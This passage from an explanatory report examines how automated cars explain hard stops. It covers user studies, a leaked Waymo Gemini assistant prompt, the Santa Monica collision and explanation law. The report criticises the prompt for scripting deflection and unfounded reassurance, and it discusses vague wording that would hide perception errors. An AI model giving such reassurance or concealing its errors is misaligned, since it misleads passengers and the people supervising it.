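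|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

After accounting for differences between people and between scenes, the researchers estimated that a wrong reason lowered comfort by 1.08 points, satisfaction by 3.24 and confidence in the driving by 1.46. When the action was also wrong, the drops were 1.85, 4.16 and 2.29. All these differences were highly statistically significant.

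The researchers removed three scenes where the driving was imperfect, so every choice to take control was under-reliance. Errors in the explanations increased under-reliance from 63% to as much as 84%. The study can't show whether explanations cause over-reliance, because the car never made a driving mistake for people to miss. It also had no version without explanations, so it is unclear whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Participants only said whether they would take control, and didn't actually do so.

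A wrong explanation may be a good reason to lose confidence in the driving. If the explainer reads the same list of objects as the planner, an explanation that calls a pedestrian a cyclist shows that the planner has the wrong label too. In Tempe, such labels led the software to predict the wrong path. But if a separate language model wrote the explanation, the driving software might have classified the pedestrian correctly. Passengers can't tell which kind of explainer the car has, so a poor explainer can make them take over from a car that is driving well.

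### How danger and difficulty changed the effect

Kaufman and Kirsh also asked participants to rate each scene's risk of harm and how difficult it was to drive, then used the scene averages in their analysis. For each extra point of risk, comfort fell by 0.43 and confidence in the driving by 0.22. People were also less willing to rely on the car in riskier scenes, but more willing in scenes that were harder to drive, perhaps because they doubted that they could do better themselves.

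A wrong reason reduced people's comfort and confidence less in more dangerous scenes. For each extra point of risk, the loss of comfort shrank by 0.43 and the loss of confidence by 0.27. This may be because danger had already made people uncomfortable, leaving less comfort to lose. By contrast, the loss of comfort grew by 0.26 for each extra point of difficulty. The loss of confidence also seemed to grow with difficulty, but that result just missed significance.

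When both the action and the reason were wrong, neither risk nor difficulty significantly affected how much comfort or confidence fell. The results for a wrong reason are somewhat uncertain because they come from 24 scenes, and the riskier scenes also tended to be more difficult (a correlation of 0.69).

When the car wrongly announced a merge that would have caused a crash, satisfaction was 0.46 lower and confidence in the driving 0.45 lower than when it announced a wrong but harmless action. The researchers suggest that developers who can improve only one part of an explanation should start with how it describes the action. For emergency braking, the reason probably deserves more work, since people in the car can already feel it braking.

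Each person saw the same scene three times with different explanations, which probably made the errors easier to notice. Participants could also see the pedestrian. A passenger reading a message wouldn't know that "a cyclist is crossing the road" was wrong, so it might reassure her as much as a correct explanation would.

### Specific words and vague ones

A developer could make the car's errors less visible by using vaguer words in its explanations. "Road user" is true of both a pedestrian and a cyclist, so it would hide the error if the car mistook one for the other. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested this with 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Each person took three automated rides of about four minutes each and heard a voice describe what the car had detected and why it acted.

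On one ride the voice used only vague terms, such as "vehicle", "road user" and "traffic sign". On the other two it used specific ones, such as "van", "cyclist" and "traffic light is red". One of the 22 explanations on the first specific ride was wrong, because it called a car a van. On the second, 12 of the 24 were wrong. For example, the voice called a pedestrian a cyclist and reported that a green light was switched off. These errors never affected the driving. People rated each ride on a seven-point scale:

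| | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wanted to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

People felt significantly less safe when half the specific explanations were wrong than when only one was. They were also more anxious on the half-wrong ride than on the ride with one error or the ride with vague explanations. They wanted to take over significantly more on the half-wrong ride than on the vague one, but not significantly more than on the ride with one error. Participants sat behind a steering wheel but could not take control, so this measures how much they wanted to take over rather than how much they relied on the car.

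Vague wording did not make people feel safer than specific wording with one error. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) state in the abstract of the study's preprint, *A Transparency Paradox?*, that vague explanations lowered feelings of safety, but the difference was 0.04 points and was not significant. In the preprint's breakdown of participants' comments by theme, 25 people described the explanations on the half-wrong ride as implausible. Six found the vague ones unintelligible; these called a traffic light a "traffic sign", for example.

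The researchers acknowledge that a 50% error rate is unrealistic, and few passengers would ride again in a car that got half its explanations wrong. It is more useful to compare the ride with vague explanations to the ride with a single error, but a small study could easily miss a modest difference between them.

### What vagueness hides

These results give developers a reason to prefer vague words, which hid every mistake without measurably reducing the feeling of safety. One participant wrote that with general terms "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". But the car's perception was no better with general terms, which only kept the participant from noticing any mistakes.

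A supervising driver is there to catch such mistakes. In the Tempe crash, the software kept changing its label for the pedestrian. A voice announcing "object ahead" would have been accurate throughout, but it would have hidden those changes, which were the best sign that something was wrong. Announcing each specific label would have produced contradictory messages within seconds, which might have made the operator look up.

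Reporting every error can also lead drivers to take over from a car that is behaving correctly, even though some errors, such as mistaking a car for a van, rarely matter. The developer can rerun the planner with a different label to see whether the label matters. In the street scene it did not, so "someone stepped out" omits nothing that affected the stop. If changing "pedestrian" to "bicycle" would have delayed the braking, a supervising driver needs to know that the label is uncertain. This test covers only one decision, and a label that made no difference there could matter on another street, so engineers should always get the specific label.

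The reason for vague wording also matters. Saying "someone" is honest when the car can't tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. But if the car is designed to always say "someone" so that nobody can catch it in a mistake, passengers can't tell from the word whether the car is uncertain. A company that judges its explanations by how anxious passengers feel has an incentive to design the car this way.

### AI advice outside driving

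Outside driving, researchers have tested more directly whether explanations help people reject bad advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out a flaw in earlier studies that seemed to show that explanations do help. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the help of an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people follow it more often will improve their score, even an explanation that doesn't help them spot its errors.

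Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In their experiments, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve results significantly more than showing the AI's confidence did. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out. The persuasive version in the invented example has a similar effect, although the explanations here were meant to inform.

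A pilot study with beer reviews suggests one reason. When the software highlighted only the words that supported its answer, people could read a positive opening and miss a negative ending. Highlighting the words for the opposite answer as well made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, but did not improve overall accuracy. Showing both sides only when the software was unsure did not significantly improve accuracy over the other kinds of explanation either. In a car, showing both sides might mean saying "Braking for a possible obstacle, which could be a shadow."

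Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they could gain, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth the trouble. The researchers tested this by varying how much effort checking took and how much people could gain from it, in a task where people and a simulated AI looked for the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions.

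In its simplest form, this trade-off favours checking when:

chance that the advice is wrong × loss from accepting wrong advice > cost of checking

An explanation can reduce over-reliance by making advice quicker to check. If the advice is wrong one time in 20 and a mistake costs £10, checking saves 50p on average. Few people would spend five minutes on that, but many would spend five seconds. A route drawn through a maze, for instance, is easier to check than to work out. By contrast, highlighted words in a review may save reading time, but anyone who wants to check the advice still has to read the rest.

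This helps reconcile the two studies. Whether an explanation reduces over-reliance seems to depend on how easily people can use it to catch a mistake. By that standard, "Braking for a stopped vehicle ahead" is a good explanation for a driver who is watching the road, because the driver can check it at a glance, while "Adjusting speed for your safety" offers nothing to check.

### When people and AI work together

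Reviews of many experiments show that people find it hard to improve on a good system. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 studies to compare people working with AI against the better of the two working alone. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse. It tended to do better when people were the stronger partner and worse when the AI was.

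The same researchers later repeated the comparison for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. They report that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results from 420 papers. But in the 171 results where the studies had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

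Studies in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. These gains may not mean that explanations helped people judge when to rely on the AI. As Bansal and colleagues argued, people who follow a stronger AI more often will improve whether or not they can recognise its errors. The researchers who did the analysis call this part of it exploratory and warn that it does not establish cause. They also checked only small samples of the agents' work, with 30 papers at each stage.

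For a supervised car, the averages suggest that as the software improves, a growing share of the driver's interventions will be mistakes. The driver may still be useful, because his job is to catch rare errors that barely affect an average. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, whereas a driver who has to second-guess every use of the brakes is repeating the car's work.

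### A driver with a second to act

In Bansal's experiments, people could read the review and the explanation before they answered. When a car brakes hard, it is already acting on its decision, and a driver who does nothing accepts it. A spoken reason would end after the car had stopped. The finding that people accept explained advice too readily may well apply to drivers, since leaving the car alone is even easier than agreeing with an answer on a screen. Making the explanation easy to check is less likely to help, because the driver has no time to check it.

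Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, looks at cars that talk with their drivers and may ask them to take over. She points out that each message or question takes attention and time the driver may need to act. People can also give higher ratings to the information they receive before a takeover without becoming more aware of the situation. Feng recommends judging such systems by whether drivers understand what is happening, rely on the car appropriately and can act in time.

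An explanation can still help with the driver's next decision. The safety driver who saw CW-Net's low value for the cyclist became more careful around cyclists before anyone had found the fault. A driver who learns after several stops that the car brakes for shadows under bridges can be ready to press the accelerator at the next bridge if the road ahead is clear. But he might also override the car when someone really is standing in the shade.

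To test this, researchers could explain a series of stops to one group of drivers and give another group no explanations. Both groups would then drive without explanations while the car made some errors of the same kind, and the researchers would count interventions as in the table of 100 situations. Such an experiment needs far more errors than a real car makes, though, and drivers who meet an error every few minutes become suspicious of everything the car does. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow how people's reliance develops over time.

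### A passenger who cannot check

Feng notes that passengers in a driverless car can state preferences and ask questions without having to take over. They cannot override a stop, so counting interventions cannot measure how much they rely on the car. Their reliance shows in slower decisions, such as whether to end the ride, report a fault or use the service again. A single explanation is weak evidence for any of these decisions, particularly if passengers were looking at their phones and cannot compare it with what happened.

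Suppose that of 100 hard stops that a car attributes to pedestrians, 80 were for real people and 20 were for shadows. If the car gives the same explanation every time, "Someone stepped out", the passenger learns nothing about which kind of stop she has just been through. The chance that there was a real pedestrian is 80% before she hears the sentence and 80% afterwards. Now suppose the car adds "but I may have been mistaken" when its perception was doubtful, and that this happens in 15 of the 20 false stops and 8 of the 80 real ones:

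| What the passenger hears | Real pedestrians | Shadows | Chance that the pedestrian was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone stepped out" | 72 | 5 | 94% |
| "Someone stepped out, but I may have been mistaken" | 8 | 15 | 35% |

Telling her that the car is uncertain gives her useful evidence that she could not have gathered herself. It also makes the plain sentence more informative, because the car no longer uses it for every stop. The numbers are invented, and the benefit depends on the car reporting uncertainty mainly when it is wrong. If it reported as much uncertainty about real pedestrians as about shadows, the extra words would only worry her.

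Showing people that the car is uncertain may not change what they do, even when the uncertainty is well founded. The review by Raees and Papangelis lists showing uncertainty among the measures with no clear effect on appropriate reliance, though the people in those studies were deciding whether to accept advice. A passenger deciding whether to report a false stop has more time to think about the information the car gave her, and no experiment described here has tested whether she would use it.

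## What are passengers told today, and what are they owed?

Passengers in today's automated cars rarely hear why the car braked. They usually get a screen, a few status messages and a way to reach support, and have to work out the reason from those.

### Screens and support lines

A Waymo passenger can open CarView, a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives. The same screen shows the route and arrival time and has buttons to pull over and call support. These functions appear in instructions for a Waymo voice assistant, which Wong published in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*.

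Waymo has since redesigned the screens for the Ojai, a vehicle it built for ride-hailing. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes three screens whose content depends on where passengers sit. Someone riding alone in the right rear seat gets full controls, while the other two screens may show a simple trip status or a media player. A Calm Mode dims the screen and shows very little about the trip.

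A live picture is a poor way to explain a sudden stop, because a pedestrian who caused it may have disappeared from the screen before the passenger looks up. The car could keep the pedestrian's outline on the screen for a few seconds and mark it as the reason for the stop. In Calm Mode, the passenger may have no picture at all.

Tesla's screen shows the lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights that the cameras detect, along with the path that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) plans to take. After an emergency-braking warning, the driver can often guess the reason from the picture.

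Each of the four passengers in a Zoox has a touchscreen for things like music, temperature and trip progress, and can call a support agent. The seats face each other, so two passengers ride with their backs to the road ahead and can't see a pedestrian step out in front of the car, even if they are paying attention.

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto shows much more. In early 2025 it introduced a display called AI reasoning visualisation, which combines a heat map, the driving network's candidate paths, and text from a vision-language model, a language model that can process images. At the time, a fast network did the driving, with advisory input from the slower language model. A hard stop in 1.3 seconds would have come from the fast network or a separate emergency brake, so the text was unlikely to be its cause. Li Auto later moved to a single model that handles both language and driving. Editing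 tests like those researchers ran on Alpamayo and AutoVLA could check whether that model's text explains its braking.

### The assistant that could not discuss the driving

A voice assistant seems the obvious way to answer a passenger's question. In late 2025 Jane Manchun Wong, who takes apps apart to find unreleased features, found instructions for one in Waymo's app (Dataconomy, 2025). The assistant ran on Google's Gemini, and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) was more than 1,200 lines long.

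If a passenger questions the car's real-time actions, complains about a driving mistake or mentions an accident, the prompt requires the assistant to "never speculate on, explain, confirm, deny, or comment on" what the car did. The assistant must decline politely and move immediately to a general statement about safety. One approved reply ends "Your safety is our highest priority." The assistant also directs passengers with complaints to the feedback form in the Waymo app.

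If a nervous passenger says "That seems close", the assistant follows a different script. It acknowledges the feeling, then assures the passenger that the Waymo Driver, Waymo's driving system, has a view all around the vehicle and is designed to keep a safe distance from everything it detects.

The assistant also has a scripted answer for passengers who remark on how smooth the ride is. It is meant to say that this is wonderful to hear and that the Waymo Driver is designed for a smooth and safe journey. The assistant can therefore agree with praise of the driving but has to change the subject when a passenger criticizes it.

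The Decoder's *Waymo's leaked system prompt reveals a 1,200-line rulebook* notes that the instructions clearly distinguish the assistant from the driving system. When asked how it sees the road, for example, the assistant must say that the Waymo Driver uses sensors, not "I use sensors". This is good practice because it keeps passengers from assuming that the assistant knows what the car detected.

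A Waymo spokesperson told TechCrunch at the time that the features "may or may not" reach passengers. Some did, and 9to5Google (2026) reported the launch of Gemini in the Ojai on 29 July 2026, before the vehicle opened to the public. The assistant, still in beta, can adjust the air conditioning, give information about the journey and answer general questions, but Waymo says it has no access to real-time driving data. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) also describes it as entirely independent of the driving system.

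It is not known whether the launched version keeps the prototype's rule. The prototype had to direct passengers who wanted to stop to a button on the screen, but the launched assistant accepts a spoken request to pull over. Waymo has evidently revised the instructions since December, so the old text doesn't establish what the assistant now says about a hard stop.

### The case for saying nothing

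If a passenger asked why the car had braked, an assistant without driving data would be guessing. A language model could easily answer that there was a pedestrian, because pedestrians are a common reason for braking in cities. The prototype's instructions forbid this kind of invention in other places too, and require the assistant to admit that it can't find the answer when it lacks information.

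Kaufman and Kirsh found that people who heard a wrong reason for a correct manoeuvre lost confidence in the driving itself. An error-prone assistant could therefore make passengers afraid of a car that drives well.

Explaining a crash within seconds also creates a liability risk, because the explanation could become evidence in a lawsuit and nobody at the company would have looked at the logs yet. If it is wrong, the company has either blamed someone who did nothing wrong or admitted a fault that didn't exist. A lawyer would probably advise any company not to let a chatbot discuss the crash.

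### The case against

These are good arguments against letting a language model improvise an explanation, but they are weaker arguments against giving passengers any explanation, because the car has the data even if the assistant does not. CarView already displays some of it. A template could turn the planner's record into "Someone stepped out too close for gentle braking", and the assistant could read that sentence word for word. Data would only need to flow from the driving system to the assistant, so the assistant would gain no control over the car.

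Waymo's cars already send the company's own staff plain-language questions about what the cars detect. On 12 January 2026, one of them stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a remote worker the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?", according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) treats the incident as one of several that broke Texas law.

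The car was standing still when it sent the question, so it had far more time than an emergency stop allows. But the question is short and specific, and it makes clear that the car was uncertain. A passenger on board would have understood it and might have given a better answer.

The prototype also offers reassurance instead of staying silent. "Your safety is our highest priority" fails the tests for an adequate answer for the same reason as the invented example "Safety is our priority". The reply to "That seems close" is worse, because it makes a claim about what the car has perceived when the passenger may have noticed a real mistake. An assistant with no driving data has no basis for saying that the car has detected the cyclist beside it.

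A better reply for such an assistant would be "I can't see the driving data, so I don't know why the car braked. Support may be able to find out." This reply is no more likely to be wrong than the reassurance, and the passenger learns where to ask.

Withholding an explanation from passengers doesn't keep the facts out of court. The logs exist either way, and a regulator can demand them. A company worried about liability could still withhold explanations after a collision, when people are hurt and the facts are in dispute, and give them after the many hard stops without a collision.

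### What Waymo said after a car hit a child

Waymo explains some hard stops in public. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica, California, in a real version of the scene with the van. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. Waymo added that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

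The account does well on several of the tests because it gives a cause, is short, and offers a contrast. The contrast is important because an impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (Axios, 2026) called transparency at such moments foundational to earning public trust.

Investigators have since added facts the company left out. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the regulator's investigation on 28 January, describes the surroundings. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from 3 March, draws on video from a school camera and the car.

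| | Waymo's account | What investigators added |
|---|---|---|
| The child | A "young pedestrian" | A 9-year-old girl crossing in a school zone |
| Where she came from | Behind a tall SUV | Out of a car in a queue of five, then through the gap behind the SUV ahead of it |
| The surroundings | Not mentioned | School drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby |
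| The speed limit | Not mentioned | 25 mph, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone |
| People in the car | Not mentioned | None, because the car had just dropped off a passenger by the school |

NHTSA says the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB says the SUV was in a line of vehicles waiting at a stop sign. The NTSB confirms the starting speed of 17 mph but gives no speed at impact. The 6 mph figure also appears in Waymo's crash report to the government, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces, but that figure also comes from Waymo.

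The main disagreement is about which question to answer. Waymo's comparison with a human driver explains why the car hit the child at 6 mph rather than 14. It puts the human driver in "this same situation", which presumably means travelling at 17 mph when the child appears. NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby, which includes why it was going 17 mph rather than slower. Waymo's comparison could be completely true and still not answer that.

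A rough calculation shows how much the car's speed before braking could matter. Over a given distance, steady braking takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed, whatever speed it starts from. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes off 17² − 6² = 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so a car doing 15 mph that began to brake equally hard at the same point would have stopped just before it reached the child. This doesn't establish fault, because the speeds are rounded, the child would have had slightly longer to move, and 17 mph was well under the limit at the point of impact. But it shows that an explanation of the braking can leave out the decision that mattered most, which was the speed the car chose before it detected anybody.

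The child had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. A remote worker in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to move aside. It was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary account. A Reuters report of 9 November 2026, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions the NHTSA investigation into the collision but gives no outcome. It mainly covers a new inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix for school buses had worked.

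### What riders ask for

Participants in the studies by Molaei, Hamid and their colleagues wanted specific information, such as why the car had made a particular move or whether it had noticed a pedestrian. A general statement about safety doesn't give them this information, and it still interrupts passengers who prefer quiet.

Those studies used videos or virtual-reality headsets, so they are a poor guide to what blind passengers want. Blind passengers would benefit more from a spoken explanation than almost anyone else, because they feel the same jolt but can't see the road or the on-screen picture of detected objects, and they may have no sighted companion to ask. Low-vision passengers may see that the screen has changed but be unable to read it.

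The prototype assistant would have served them badly in this respect. When it couldn't do something itself, it had to direct passengers first to the in-car screen, then to the app, and last to physical controls such as door handles. Passengers started it by pressing a button on the screen, and they start the launched version with an icon there too. The prompt mentions an "assistive audio" setting in the Waymo app. That setting would suit spoken reasons after hard stops, and a company could offer such a setting to everyone, including the Zoox passengers who ride backwards.

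Deaf passengers need a written reason that stays on the screen long enough to read. It is probably safest to give the same sentence both aloud and in writing.

### Does data-protection law cover a braking decision?

European law contains something close to a right to an explanation. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 lets people subject to such decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

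An emergency stop meets some of these conditions. No human takes part in the decision, and a passenger with whiplash could argue that it affected her significantly. But the GDPR covers the processing of personal data. The car braked because of data about a pedestrian and a van, and it would have braked just as hard with a different passenger or an empty back seat. The regulation's preamble also describes the relevant decisions as evaluating "personal aspects" of someone, and gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example.

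The pedestrian has a better claim under Article 22 than the passenger, because the software processes images of her and its decision could save or kill her. But it evaluates her position and speed, which are hardly personal aspects in the way a credit record is, and the company may have no way of knowing who she was. Article 22 probably doesn't cover a braking decision for either of them. The passenger could still use Article 15 to ask for a copy of her own data, such as trip records or a cabin recording in which she appears.

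On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what an intelligible answer requires (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet ran an automated credit check. The customer wanted to know how the credit company had reached its result.

The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

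The ruling is very close to what the research on explanations recommends. The phrase "actually applied" requires a faithful explanation, and the suggestion about changed data describes a counterfactual one. A list of the pixel values behind a stop would fail this standard, and so would "Your safety is our highest priority". "If she had been 35 metres away, the car would have slowed gently" might well pass if it were true. The ruling doesn't bind a robotaxi company whose car brakes for a pedestrian, but it is about as good a legal model for explanations as a developer could find.

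Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that organisations make about them with certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit. Driving software isn't one of those systems. The Act leaves most of the regulation of AI in vehicles to vehicle-safety law, although the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A different article covers chatbots in the cabin, but it requires only that people know they are talking to an AI, not that they be told why the car stopped.

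### What vehicle rules make cars record and report

Vehicle-safety law requires a good deal of information about a hard stop, but little of it is meant for passengers:

| Rule | What it requires | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 152, on emergency braking in cars | A collision warning, for a pedestrian no later than the moment the brakes come on | The driver |
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | A time-stamped record of when each emergency manoeuvre starts and ends | Mainly authorities and investigators |
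| EU and US rules on event data recorders | Speed, braking and similar data from the seconds before a crash | Mainly crash investigators |
| US Standing General Order 2021-01 | A report on certain crashes involving automated driving | NHTSA, which publishes a redacted version |

The warning in Regulation 152 combines at least two of sound, light and vibration. It does not have to include a reason, which is sensible when the driver has about a second to act. The regulation does not require the car to give a reason afterwards either.

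Regulation 157 covers systems that let drivers take their attention off the road in certain conditions, mostly on motorways. The record it requires could show that an emergency manoeuvre began at 14:03:07, but the minimum entry does not include how the software classified the obstacle. An investigator with only that entry would know even less than one with the Tempe record, in which the changing labels revealed the fault. EU rules from 2022 also require fully driverless vehicles to let passengers request a stop and contact a remote operator. Passengers can ask the operator why the car braked, but the rules do not specifically require the operator to know.

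American event data recorders have similar limits. In December 2024, NHTSA decided to extend the period they cover from 5 to 20 seconds before a crash, which could help investigators see whether a car was already driving cautiously. Under federal law, the data belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee, not to a robotaxi passenger.

The Standing General Order produces a public account in plain words. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash the same day and filed its report five days later. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the report of another case, in which a trailer hit a stationary Waymo in Atlanta in October 2026 and the passenger went to hospital. According to the report, the car had stopped to yield to a pickup truck coming the wrong way down a one-way street. A passenger would want that sort of reason, but it reached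 the public through a government database, and only because someone needed medical transport. If the car in the scene with the van stops in time, there is no crash to report.

NHTSA can ask for much more once it investigates. In its questions about Santa Monica, which appear in a document signed by Waymo's senior director of safety, the agency requested "a brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to each collision or possible traffic violation. It asked for video alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions of where other road users would go. If that wasn't enough to interpret the driving, Waymo had to add views of the perception or planning that influenced the decision. NHTSA also asked what warning people inside and outside the vehicle would have had.

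This is the most demanding explanation anyone in the field has to give. It combines a short account in words with the evidence needed to check it, so the agency doesn't have to trust the account just because it sounds plausible.

The UK government has said it expects to have its full framework for automated vehicles in place in the second half of 2027. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows ministers to require companies to record and share data about their vehicles, and it creates inspectors who will investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame. The Act gives passengers no general right to hear why a car braked, though ministers could make such an explanation a condition of the permits that passenger services will need.
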